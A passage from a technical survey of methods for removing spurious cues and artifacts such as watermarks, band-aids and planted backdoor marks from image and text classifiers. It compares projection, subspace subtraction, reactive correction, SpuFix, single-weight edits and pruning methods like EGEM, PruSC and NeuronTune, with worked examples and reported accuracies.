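The projection uses one vector for two jobs, since $v$ both measures how much of the artifact an image contains and gives the direction to subtract. These jobs can call for different vectors. In the example, cardboard never activates the second unit, so the second unit alone is the best measure of the strokes, even though the strokes move both units. Measuring with $u = (0,\,1.25)$ and subtracting along $v$ gives $x-(u\cdot x)\,v$:

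| | Plain cardboard | Watermarked box |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | $(1,\,0)$ | $(2,\,1)$ |
| Second unit set to zero | $(1,\,0)$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| Projection along $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | $(0.64,\,-0.48)$ | $(0.80,\,-0.60)$ |
| Measured with $u$, subtracted along $v$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1.25,\,0)$ |

The edit in the last row removes only the strokes, as muting the stroke feature of the sparse autoencoder did. It requires a person or a training procedure to find the direction for cardboard as well as the one for the strokes. With thousands of features and only a few hundred units, every $u$ overlaps with some useful features.

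Bareeva and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the direction in which an artifact shifts a network's representation. They added artifacts to clean images, measured the actual shift, and compared its direction with each estimate by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Support vector machines did poorly, with similarities between 0.00 and 0.43 across three networks and four artifacts. A "pattern" estimate, which follows how activations change on average when the artifact is present, usually did much better. For the green box in ResNet-18, its similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the support vector machine.

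This makes sense if a support vector machine learns something like $u$. It finds the direction that separates the two sets most cleanly, which needn't be the direction of the artifact's effect. Projecting along such a vector may do little harm to clean images but leave much of the artifact behind.

### How well projection worked

Anders and colleagues applied the projection to a VGG-16 and checked it on 100 ImageNet classes. One target was the class "stole". Many of its photographs show the garment on a mannequin, so the model had come to use the mannequin's head as a cue. On ordinary images, the average scores of the right class and of "stole" changed by no more than 0.03, on a scale where each image's largest score is 1.

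To test the repair, they added the estimated artifact direction to the representations of all the images. At a middle layer, this lowered the average score of the right class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the "stole" score from 0.11 to 0.53. Projection returned the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. But projection removes movement along the same direction that the test adds, so the scores were almost certain to recover whether or not that direction represented mannequin heads. They acknowledge this, and they used heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a score, to check what each direction represented.

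The heat maps were mostly reassuring, but there were some failures. Several photographs of stoles have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person wearing the same blue stole. At a late layer, projection reduced the influence of the blue stole and increased that of the corners. The example images gave the support vector machine no basis for separating the two features, so this entanglement came from the photographs, regardless of how the network's units encoded them.

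On ISIC 2019, after the same kind of artificial shift at a middle layer, projecting out the band-aid direction raised the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.96. The heat maps at that layer were blurry, and the mole often lost influence along with the band-aid. At a deeper layer, band-aids lost influence and moles gained it.

The clearest case of a correction removing more than the artifact comes from Anders and colleagues, who trained a network to predict gender from Adience, a collection of face photographs. The network had 94.0% accuracy and treated a shirt collar as a sign of a man. They estimated the collar direction from hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars. Adding this direction raised the network's average probability for "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection then lowered it to 0.40 instead of returning it to 0.51. The heat maps suggest that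 the direction also covered uncovered ears, which often appear with collars in these photographs.

The projection corrected some of the network's errors but also spoiled some of its right answers. The share of errors corrected was larger than the share of right answers spoiled, but overall accuracy still fell because 94% of the answers had already been right. In photographs of women with collars, the collar did not reliably lose influence, and in one example it gained some. The direction came only from photographs of men, because collars are rare in photographs of women.

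Class Artifact Compensation also has a version with retraining, which avoids some of this overreach. It adds the artifact direction to the representations of random images from every class, much like pasting the mark onto the images themselves. Further training then lets the later layers' weights shift to other evidence. In 100-class ImageNet tests, this did not change clean accuracy. The method still depends on how well the estimated direction captures the artifact. For "ocarina", a small wind instrument, the direction seems to have only partly captured the colourful pattern on the instruments, and the retrained network still relied on some of that pattern.

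### Subtracting a subspace from the carton score

A mark that varies in size, script and position may take several directions to represent, and these span a subspace. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* divides a layer into such subspaces without examples labelled for the artifact, and tests the result on the carton watermark.

The method looks at two vectors for each image. One is the activations $a$. The other, $c$, records how strongly the class score responds to each activation. If the columns of the matrix $U_k$ are the directions of subspace $k$, that subspace contributes

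$$R_k = (U_k^Ta)\cdot(U_k^Tc)$$

to the score. The subspaces lie at right angles to one another and fill the whole layer, so their contributions add up to the total. An optimisation procedure then rotates them until each contributes strongly to some images of the class, which tends to put different kinds of evidence into different subspaces.

The researchers split a middle layer of VGG-16 into four subspaces using training images of cartons. Heat maps showed that one of the four responded mainly to the Chinese characters. Its contribution separated watermarked cartons from other cartons with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best group found by clustering ordinary heat maps. To repair the classifier, they subtracted this subspace's contribution from the "carton" score.

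Even the right subspace contains some honest evidence, as the two-unit example shows. Let the "carton" score again be the first activation plus half the second, and let the watermark subspace be the single direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$:

| | Score | Part through the watermark direction | Score without that part | Score without the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, no mark, $(1.25,\,0)$ | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
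| Same box, marked, $(2,\,1)$ | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.88 |

Subtracting the whole contribution makes the mark irrelevant but lowers the clean box's score by 60%. The researchers therefore subtract only the amount by which the contribution exceeds its average over carton training images. If half of those images are marked, the average in this example is 1.375, and the clean box's score does not change. The marked box keeps an advantage because the average includes marked cartons. The real training set has the same problem, since it includes many watermarked cartons.

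The test used validation images of "carton" and the four classes that VGG-16 most often confuses with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". Adding Chinese watermarks to 25% of the non-carton images reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 percentage points, while retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8.

These five classes have 250 validation images in ImageNet, so the two gains would be 9 and 12 images, which is too small a difference to rank the methods. The subtraction did not require anyone to make watermarked images or decide how many to use, but someone did have to recognise the watermark in the heat maps, and the network has to recalculate the contribution $R_k$ for every new image.

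The test also covers only the classes closest to "carton". The subtraction changes only the "carton" score, so a watermark that pushes a picture toward another class keeps its full effect.

### Repairing only the images that need it

Projection affects every image, and most of the harm comes from changing those without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Because hurdles have stripes, removing the hurdle direction may also weaken the evidence that a zebra is not a horse. They propose reactive correction, which applies the projection only when a condition holds.

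The network first processes the image normally. If the condition is met, the layers after the correction run a second time on the projected representation. Bareeva and colleagues tested these conditions:

- **Class.** The network predicts a class that the artifact is known to favour. A predicted "horse" gets the correction and a predicted "zebra" doesn't.
- **Artifact.** A separate support vector machine, working on the same layer, detects the artifact.
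- **Both.** The correction runs only if the class and the detector agree.

They suggest other triggers, such as the artifact's measured influence on the prediction or an expert's decision based on the heat map, but don't test them.

With several artifacts, the conditions also choose which directions to remove. If the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions, the correction is

$$h(x) = x - V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T(x-z)$$

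The middle factor allows for directions that aren't at right angles to each other.

One test used a ten-class version of FunnyBirds, with up to ten background objects added to half the training pictures of a single class. That class and three others differ only in the beak, so the objects were an easy shortcut. The other test used ISIC 2019, whose photographs already contain band-aids, skin markers and reflections. A second version of the skin test set had a reflection pasted onto every photograph. All the projections used the pattern estimate and acted after the last convolutional layer.

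| Test images | Network | Original | Always corrected | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| | VGG-16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Skin, clean | ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| | VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
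| | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Skin, reflection on every image | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| | VGG-16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Removing ten directions from every bird picture left the networks' accuracy at or below the 10% expected from guessing. These directions overlapped heavily with those representing the birds. In EfficientNet-B0, one object's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a class whose training pictures never contained the objects.

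On the skin photographs, the corrected EfficientNet-B0 did worse than its 51.5% accuracy suggests. Its F1 score averaged over the eight diagnoses, which gives small classes the same weight as large ones, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that gave every photograph the same diagnosis and was right for 51.5% of them would also average 8.5%, with an F1 score of 68% for that diagnosis and zero for the other seven. The corrected network had therefore probably stopped distinguishing the photographs at all.

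Anders and colleagues saw almost no harm on clean images, which is hard to reconcile completely with the other results. They removed one direction at a time, taken from a support vector machine. Judging by the similarity measurements, this may have removed little of either the artifact or the other features. Using pattern estimates removed more of both.

The conditions restore clean accuracy almost to its original level, but the last three rows show that they do so partly by correcting too little. When every image had a reflection, the artifact condition recovered at most 7.5 points and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about four. The detectors may have missed many of these pasted reflections, since their 92% to 98% accuracy was measured on natural ones. The class condition gained more, 8 to 28 points, because it doesn't depend on detecting the reflection.

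The class condition failed on the green-box backdoor in ResNet-18, where the box direction also carried the features of the second bird. The network correctly classified every clean bird of that kind, so each one triggered the correction, which moved it into the other class. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same as with constant correction. The test set seems to have had 67 clean birds of the first kind and 100 of the second, so the network was apparently putting all 167 in the first class, which would give 40.1% accuracy. The artifact condition avoided this, keeping 97.6% clean accuracy and raising accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 97.0%.

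In the two other networks, no version of the correction improved accuracy on birds with a box, the backdoor artifact, from its original 27.3% for VGG-16 and 6.1% for EfficientNet-B0. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single direction may not be enough, and that the projection can still damage useful features in images that contain the artifact.

Reactive correction also can't be reduced to a weight edit. The projection alone can be merged into the next layer's weights, but a rule that checks each input can't. Whoever uses the network has to run the check, sometimes run part of the network a second time, and keep the detector working as the images change. Suppressing CLIP attention heads only when they fire, as Liu and colleagues do, has the same drawback, though their check is a simple threshold inside the network.

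### Removing a cue from one class

A cue may be spurious for one class and useful for another, as stripes are for horses and zebras respectively. SpuFix, a method from 2023, therefore changes the score of a single class and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

For every class, SpuFix takes the products of activation and weight that add up to the class score, collects them over the class's training images and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each direction, or component, contributes an amount $\alpha_l$ to the class score. A person looks at the images that activate a component most, along with heat maps and a generated picture of what the component responds to, and marks it as spurious or not. The repaired score is

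$$s'_k = s_k - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}}\max(\alpha_l,\,0)$$

The "max" means a spurious component can no longer raise the score but can still lower it. It also means the repair requires slightly more than a change of weights, since the network has to calculate each $\alpha_l$ and discard the negative ones.

The developers labeled components of a ResNet-50 that they had trained to withstand small deliberate distortions. They then transferred the labels to other networks by finding the direction in each network that rises and falls with the labeled component over the same training images, so the labeling doesn't have to be repeated.

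To test the repair, they collected 75 images for each of 100 classes, all showing the cue but not the object, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds. They again used AUC to measure how well the class probability separates these images from real images of the class. The original ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, not much better than chance. SpuFix raised the average to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the repair, the network usually gave a higher "bookshop" probability to pictures without a bookshop than to pictures of one.

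The developers had used the same components to find the test images, which favours the method. As a check, they gathered 30 more pictures without any such filter:

| Class | Cue in the picture | Wrongly given that class, before | After | Average probability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | Canal or buildings | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
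| Flagpole | US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The sample is small, but the drop in probability is large for all three.

The repair helped less when transferred to other networks. ResNet-101 improved from 0.748 to 0.795 with no loss of accuracy, while the largest and most accurate networks gained only about 0.005. Those networks already relied less on these cues, and a direction matched from a much smaller network probably captures only some of the cues they use.

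Repairing one class can shift the error to another. Once the flag could no longer support "flagpole", the network labeled four of the ten flags "parachute". ImageNet has no class for a flag, so some wrong answer was inevitable. A watermarked picture of a goldfish does have a correct class, but removing the characters' effect on the "carton" score helps only if the network doesn't then choose another wrong class. Bykov and colleagues found several other classes that respond to Chinese characters, and each would need its own repair. Even repairing all of them would not help when the text lowers the score of the correct class.

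### Changing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) try to remove a shortcut with the smallest possible edit. They treat a spurious feature as a fictitious class within a real one. For example, a network that classifies hair colour might have learned "man" as one of several sub-classes of "not blond". A method that can make a network forget a whole class can then also make it forget this fictitious one.

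Their procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the network, freeze every layer except the last, and train the last layer to recognise the spurious feature as a class of its own.
2. Score each connection for how much it matters to that class.
3. Change the weight of the connection with the highest score, so that the boundary that picks out the class ends up at right angles to where it was.
4. Make the same change in the original network.

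For a connection $e$ and a class $c$, the score is

$$\Gamma^c(e) = \frac{H(G)}{H(A)}\times G^c\times A^c$$

$A^c$ is the total activation the connection receives from images of class $c$, and $G^c$ is the total sensitivity of the error to the connection's weight over the same images. $H$ is entropy, which is high when a quantity is spread evenly over the classes and low when one class dominates. The denominator favours connections that are active for few classes, since activity across all classes gives little information about which class an image belongs to. The numerator favours connections whose weight affects the error for many classes, on the argument that such connections help distinguish more pairs of classes.

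This numerator fits poorly with the method's aim. Hakemi and colleagues want a connection that is as exclusive as possible to the class they are removing, so that the edit doesn't affect other classes. Changing a weight that many classes are sensitive to is likely to affect many of them.

Changing one weight is also not necessarily a small change. Suppose the weights leading to a class are $(w_1, w_2, \dots)$ and only $w_1$ may move. Taken literally, the right angle fixes its new value:

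$$w_1' = -\frac{w_2^2+w_3^2+\dots}{w_1}$$

With weights $(2,\,1)$, the new pair is $(-0.5,\,1)$. An image with activations $(2,\,1)$ used to score 5 and now scores 0. The first unit used to raise the score of an image that activates only that unit, and now lowers it slightly. If $w_1$ holds only a small part of the total squared length, its new value is very large. With 2,048 weights of equal size, it would be 2,047 times as large as before, with the opposite sign. The method therefore needs one connection to dominate the cue, which is the opposite of entanglement.

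Users can also apply the edit partially. Hakemi and colleagues argue that few cues are purely spurious, since a sea background does help to recognise a seagull in ordinary photographs, and that a repair should let its user decide how much of the cue to keep. This is useful for entangled features, where removing the whole cue does the most harm. They report results that match or beat those of methods that change how the network trains, with little or no loss in the other classes. These results come from their test cases, and the geometry does not guarantee that a cue spread over many units would respond the same way.

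### What each repair has to know

| Repair | Examples needed | What a person has to decide | Change to the weights only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Images of one class with and without the artifact | Which images show it | Yes |
| Subtracting a subspace | Training images of the affected class | Which subspace is the artifact | No |
| Reactive correction | As for projection, and more for a detector | Which classes the artifact favours, for the class condition | No |
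| SpuFix | Training images of the affected class | Which components are spurious | Almost |
| Single-weight edit | Images showing the feature, to train the copy | Which feature to remove, and how far | Yes |

The subspace method and SpuFix don't need examples sorted by artifact. They find candidate cues, which a person then judges. This suits cues that nobody can cut out or paste in, such as the canal around a gondola. But both methods work within one class, so they help little with a mark that causes errors across hundreds of classes.

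Projection may not repair the classifier at all if the examples used to estimate the artifact direction are poor. Bareeva and colleagues estimated the band-aid direction in EfficientNet-B0 from two sets of photographs and compared each estimate with the shift that adding a band-aid causes. The pattern estimate from pairs of identical photographs with and without a pasted band-aid had a cosine similarity of 0.45 with that shift. The estimate from the dataset's natural photographs had a similarity of −0.08, so it was nearly orthogonal to the shift. The comparison somewhat favors the pasted pairs, because the shift was also measured with pasted band-aids. Still, photographs with a natural band-aid differ from the rest in many other ways, and an estimate made from them can pick up any of those differences.

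## Can pruning help when no one has examples of the artifact?

All the repairs so far needed images that contained the artifact, or at least training images in which a person could recognise it. Someone who downloads another organisation's classifier may have neither. Linhardt and colleagues describe a third party that trains a network on horse photographs, many of them with a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The user receives the network without its training data. Their own horse pictures have no tags. The network classifies these pictures correctly, and heat maps show that the score depends on the horse. The user sees no fault until the network classifies a picture of a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

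If the user suspects a particular mark and can draw it, they can paste it onto clean images and score the units as Bykov and colleagues did. This doesn't help with marks that nobody has thought of, or with cues that somebody can name but not reproduce, such as the look of images from one hospital's scanner. Linhardt and colleagues designed their soft pruning for these cases. It weakens every part of the network that is barely used on the user's images, in case one of those parts carries a shortcut.

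### Keeping what the clean images use

They call the method Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, or EGEM. The "explanation" is the kind of calculation behind a heat map, which divides the class score among the network's connections. In its simplest form, the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer contributes

$$R_{ij} = a_i\,w_{ij}\,d_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, and $d_j$ measures how strongly unit $j$ affects the output. EGEM looks for new weights that minimise

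$$\sum_{ij}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_iw_{ij}d_j-a_iw^{\text{old}}_{ij}d_j\big)^2+\lambda\,(w_{ij}d_j)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the user's images. The first term keeps every contribution close to its old value. The second penalises exposure, meaning how strongly the output would react if unit $i$ became active. It doesn't contain $a_i$, so it also penalises connections from units that stay inactive on all the user's images. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

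Each weight appears in only one part of the sum, so we can solve for it separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(w_{ij}-w^{\text{old}}_{ij})\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]=0$$

If we assume that $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$ cancels, leaving

$$w_{ij}=c_i\,w^{\text{old}}_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

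The factor $c_i$ is the same for all connections leaving unit $i$, so the method amounts to multiplying each unit's activation by a fixed number between 0 and 1. For a convolutional channel, Linhardt and colleagues sum its activations over the image, then apply one factor to the whole map.

With $\lambda=0.1$, a unit that is often active on the user's images and has $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=0.9$ keeps $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=90\%$ of its activation. A unit with $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=0.001$ keeps $0.001/0.101$, or about 1%. A unit whose average squared activation equals $\lambda$ keeps half.

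The heat maps no longer appear in the final formula and matter only for choosing which images to use. The user is supposed to include only images on which the prediction and its explanation look right, but in the main experiments Linhardt and colleagues accepted every correctly classified image without the mark. These experiments therefore test pruning by activity, without any human judgement of heat maps.

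### Pruning combinations of units

The simple rule fails when the shortcut shares its units with useful features. Suppose a two-unit layer represents three clean pictures as $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, and a watermark adds $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. Both units are active on clean pictures, with $\mathbb{E}[a^2]\approx4.67$, so with $\lambda=0.1$ each keeps 98% of its activation and the watermark's effect shrinks by only 2%.

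But the clean pictures never vary in the watermark's direction, because their two activations are always equal. Linhardt and colleagues make use of this in a second version, PCA-EGEM. It applies principal component analysis to the clean representations and prunes the components instead of the units:

$$h_k=U_k^T(a-\bar a),\qquad h_k\leftarrow c_k\,h_k,\qquad a\leftarrow\bar a+\sum_k U_kh_k$$

$U_k$ is the direction of component $k$, $\bar a$ is the average clean representation, and $c_k$ is computed with the same formula as before, with $h_k$ in place of $a_i$. In the example, the first component is the direction $(1,1)$, which keeps 93%, and the second is $(1,-1)$, which keeps nothing. The marked version of the middle picture, $(2.5,\,1.5)$, returns to $(2,2)$. The clean picture $(3,3)$ becomes $(2.93,\,2.93)$.

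Projection removes only one known artifact direction, whereas PCA-EGEM weakens every direction that the clean images don't use. Any part of the watermark that lies along $(1,1)$ survives.

An experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows why the second version was necessary. Linhardt and colleagues trained networks with four different shortcuts for the digit 8: a small mark in the corner, blur, a missing lower part, and a change of colour. The simple version fixed the network trained with the corner mark but lowered accuracy in the other three cases. PCA-EGEM did well on all four. The researchers also found that the corner mark's effect on the activations was concentrated in fewer units than the effects of the other shortcuts.

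### Tests on digits, skin and cartons

For the main tests, they chose artifacts they already knew about, removed them from the images used for pruning, and then pasted them onto every test image. They pruned with 700 correctly classified images per class, repeating some images when a class had too few. The table describes how PCA-EGEM did:

| Task | Mark | Share of the affected class's training images | Result |
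|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | Three pixels in the corner of "8" | 70% | Almost no gap between clean and marked images, but about 4 points of accuracy lost on both |
| Eight skin diagnoses (ISIC) | Coloured patch | 1.5% | Artifact-test accuracy up by more than 10 points, clean accuracy kept |
| "Carton" against "crate", "envelope" or "packet" | Chinese watermark and web address | 43.8% | Best method on marked images, except against "envelope" |
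| "Mountain bike" against "bicycle built for two" | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain on marked images |

They compared both versions of EGEM with three alternatives that use the same clean images. One fine-tunes all the layers. The other two change only the last layer: one learns new weights from the labels, and the other reproduces the old scores with smaller weights. On ISIC, none of the five methods completely removed the patch's influence, and only PCA-EGEM gained more than 10 points on marked images. Fine-tuning did best at separating "carton" from "envelope". On the mountain bikes, no method improved on the original network, perhaps because the frame had little effect on that network and any pruning loses some accuracy.

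Fine-tuning on ISIC raised clean accuracy and left accuracy on marked images about the same. This is expected because the change to a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit it comes from, so if a unit is inactive on every available image, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights leading out of it. Retraining on clean data can therefore leave a shortcut intact. It can also create a new shortcut from quirks of the small dataset, which pruning can't do because it only reduces the network's sensitivity.

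The method also works on text. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews used to train a film review classifier. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After PCA-EGEM, the classifier scored 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% on those with the sentence.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence that pruning removes only the shortcut than they seem. Each task has two classes, so pruning could remove whatever the network uses to recognise the other 998 without lowering any of the reported accuracies. Keeping all 1,000 classes would require clean images of each.

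### Choosing the strength without seeing the artifact

The user has to decide how hard to prune. Linhardt and colleagues prune several layers and reduce the decision to a single number, $\alpha$. If there are $L$ layers to prune, the average factor in layer $l$ should be at most

$$\tau_l=1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{l-1}{L-1}$$

and a search finds the $\lambda$ for each layer that achieves this. With five layers and $\alpha=0.2$, the targets are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first layer stays as it was and the last loses the most.

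This schedule is a convenience and may suit some artifacts badly. It prunes least near the input, where the coloured skin patches separate best. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data. It found that shortcuts are spread over the whole network, and that shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature and deep layers by losing the useful ones. It concluded that the choice of layers to repair should depend on the dataset and the network.

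Without marked images, one cannot pick the $\alpha$ that gives the highest accuracy on them. Clean images can show how much pruning hurts ordinary accuracy, but not how much it helps against the shortcut. The rule is therefore to prune as hard as possible while keeping accuracy on held-out clean images within a set margin of the original. Linhardt and colleagues call this margin the slack. With no slack, the rule would tend to choose the weakest pruning, which may do nothing about the shortcut.

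They could see the effect of the slack in their experiments because they did have marked images. On most tasks, more slack at first narrowed the gap between clean and marked accuracy or kept it small. Beyond a point that varied between tasks, both accuracies fell because pruning had begun to remove useful features. They used 5% in the main tests, which was too much for MNIST, where zero slack would have repaired the network with no loss. With 1% slack, marked accuracy on the carton tasks suffered, especially against "packet". The best value differed even among the three carton tasks, which share a watermark. They recommend 1% to 5% as a rule of thumb, with lower values for small samples.

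The range comes from a few artifacts whose effects researchers could measure. A user with an unknown artifact can't tell whether their case resembles MNIST, the cartons or the mountain bikes, where leaving the network alone would have been better.

### Rare features look like shortcuts

The main objection to this kind of pruning is that the user's images can lack valid features as well as artifacts. The formula uses only $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, which is low for both a unit that detects copyright tags and one that detects an unusual form of melanoma.

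Suppose a user of the skin classifier has equal numbers of images for the eight diagnoses. A sign appears in one of every hundred images of one diagnosis, and a unit has an activation of 1 when the sign is present and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=1/800=0.00125$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the unit keeps 1.2% of its activation. The slack doesn't prevent this, because losing the sign would barely lower clean accuracy. A 5-point limit over eight equal classes would even allow accuracy on one diagnosis to fall by 40 points.

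Small samples are more likely to miss useful features, which pruning can then remove. A random sample of 25 images has only about a 22% chance of including a feature that occurs in 1% of images. Linhardt and colleagues repeated their tests with 25 to 700 images per class. Pruning with few images still improved accuracy on marked images in most cases, but clean accuracy tended to fall, which they attributed to useful features missing from the sample.

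They also looked for side effects on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Their network classified hair as blond or not with 93% accuracy. They pruned it using 200 photographs of each class, and this time they checked the heat maps, accepting a photograph only if at least 75% of the evidence lay where hair normally is. They then measured recall, the share of blond people the network identified as blond, in groups such as men or people with glasses.

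The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning weakened this effect, and recall rose considerably for men and for people with a necktie or a goatee. Recall fell substantially for people wearing hats and people in blurry photographs. Their hair is hard to see, so the original network had probably relied on weak cues such as lipstick or heavy make-up, which pruning removed. Losing these cues is less serious than losing a rare sign of melanoma, because the cues are themselves spurious. But both losses occurred because the images that depended on the feature were too rare in the sample for pruning to spare it.

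Linhardt and colleagues suggest, but don't test, keeping the original network as a safeguard and comparing its outputs with the pruned network's during use. Where the two disagree, the pruning has either removed a shortcut or damaged something useful, and a person can look at the image to decide which. This requires running a second network on every image, but it would give people their first chance to see the artifact.

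The method can also fail by leaving the shortcut in place. It assumes that clean images don't activate the units or directions that carry the artifact. If some do, as images of fences or bamboo might when the artifact is Chinese characters, pruning won't remove those units or directions. Many backdoor defences make the same assumption, which the next section discusses.

### Finding the cue in unsorted training images

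A user who has the training data is in a better position, even if nobody has noticed the artifact, because the data includes images that contain it. Several methods use only class labels to try to find the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of spuriousity*, start from the idea that a network that relies on a cue will give similar representations to images that share it. They checked this on a CelebA network for blond hair by sorting its representations into eight clusters. About 97% of the images in a cluster were of the same gender, although neither the training nor the clustering had used gender labels. Their method, PruSC, uses such clusters to decide which weights to remove:

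1. Cluster the training images by their representations in the last hidden layer.
2. Select about 10% of the images, with equal numbers from each class, spread over the clusters. Include all images that ended up in a cluster dominated by another class.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each one. The training rewards correct classification and a small number of remaining weights. It also rewards similar representations for images of one class from different clusters, and dissimilar ones for images in the same cluster.
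4. Delete the masked weights, about half of the total, and fine-tune the rest for a few rounds.

These are the worst-group accuracies of a ResNet-50:

| | Knows which images have the cue? | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 49.7% | 34.4% | 63.3% |
| Last layer retrained on the images from step 2 | No | 67.7% | 48.8% | 74.6% |
| PruSC | No | 89.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
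| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Yes | 88.3% | 77.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.7% | 59.0% | 87.0% |

The ISIC result is the most relevant to artifacts. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had coloured patches and none of the malignant ones did, so the network had never seen a malignant lesion with a patch, the group on which PruSC gained 40 points. The researchers had to make artificial examples of that group before they could run the two methods that use labels for the cue. Average accuracy on the test images fell slightly, from 86.9% to 86.1%.

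Ahsan and colleagues achieved nearly as much as PruSC on a similar version of ISIC by labelling 50 images and muting features. PruSC deletes half the weights, so it is not a narrow edit. It probably also needs the artifact to be common, since a mark on 1.5% of one class is unlikely to form its own cluster.

The result on Waterbirds may be weaker because pruning removed valid features. Le and colleagues suggest that their 10% sample, chosen without species labels, lacked information about some kinds of birds, and that the mask deleted weights needed to recognise them.

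Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look at the network's mistakes instead. For each class $y$ and each unit $i$ in the last hidden layer, they calculate

$$\delta_i^y=\text{median of } a_i \text{ on misclassified images of } y\;-\;\text{median of } a_i \text{ on correctly classified ones}$$

Suppose a unit responds to land backgrounds. Its median activation might be 0.9 on waterbirds the network misclassifies, which are mostly on land, and 0.1 on those it classifies correctly. The unit's score is the difference, 0.8, and any unit with a positive score counts as biased. Zheng and colleagues set all biased units to zero, retrain the last layer with equal numbers from each class, and repeat.

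| | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 72.6% |
| Last layer retrained, no units zeroed | 53.9% | 82.7% |
| NeuronTune | 83.1% | 92.2% |
| NeuronTune, units chosen on training images | 58.5% | 78.0% |

Zeroing the units accounts for 29 of the 36 points gained on CelebA, but only about half of the gain on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell by about three points on each. The last row shows that NeuronTune needs mistakes the network makes on images outside its training set. This limits its use on unknown artifacts, because those images must include cases where the shortcut fails. The Waterbirds validation set includes such cases because it shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. A validation set like ImageNet's, with no watermarked pictures, would give NeuronTune no watermark errors to learn from.

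Scaling the biased units down instead of removing them barely changed worst-group accuracy. With half of the validation set used for retraining, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.3% when the units were set to zero, 71.5% when they kept a fifth of their activation, and 73.0% when they kept all of it. Scaling probably had little effect because retraining can undo it by making the weights five times as large. Soft pruning works in EGEM because nothing is trained afterwards.

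NeuronTune relies on retraining to make up for the useful features it removes along with each unit. It also removes a unit for every class as soon as one class flags it. Zheng and colleagues argue that a unit that is biased for one class can't be essential for another, but stripes, for example, are misleading for horses and essential for zebras. Removing units this way hardly matters with two classes, but their largest image test had only nine, and with 1,000 classes each unit would have 1,000 chances to be flagged.

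NeuronTune can also remove rare valid features. If most of the misclassified waterbirds belong to one unusual species, a unit that detects that species' plumage gets a positive score, and NeuronTune removes it, even though the network needed to learn to use that evidence better.

Le, Schlötterer and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples*, limit the influence of units rather than pruning them. They identify a small set of images where the model relies on a spurious attribute, find the units in an intermediate layer that matter most for those predictions, and penalise their impact during training. This doesn't require balanced held-out data or examples of every combination of class and cue. The benchmark site Wizwand lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on Waterbirds for this method, against 79.8% for PruSC, though the two may have started from different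 networks.

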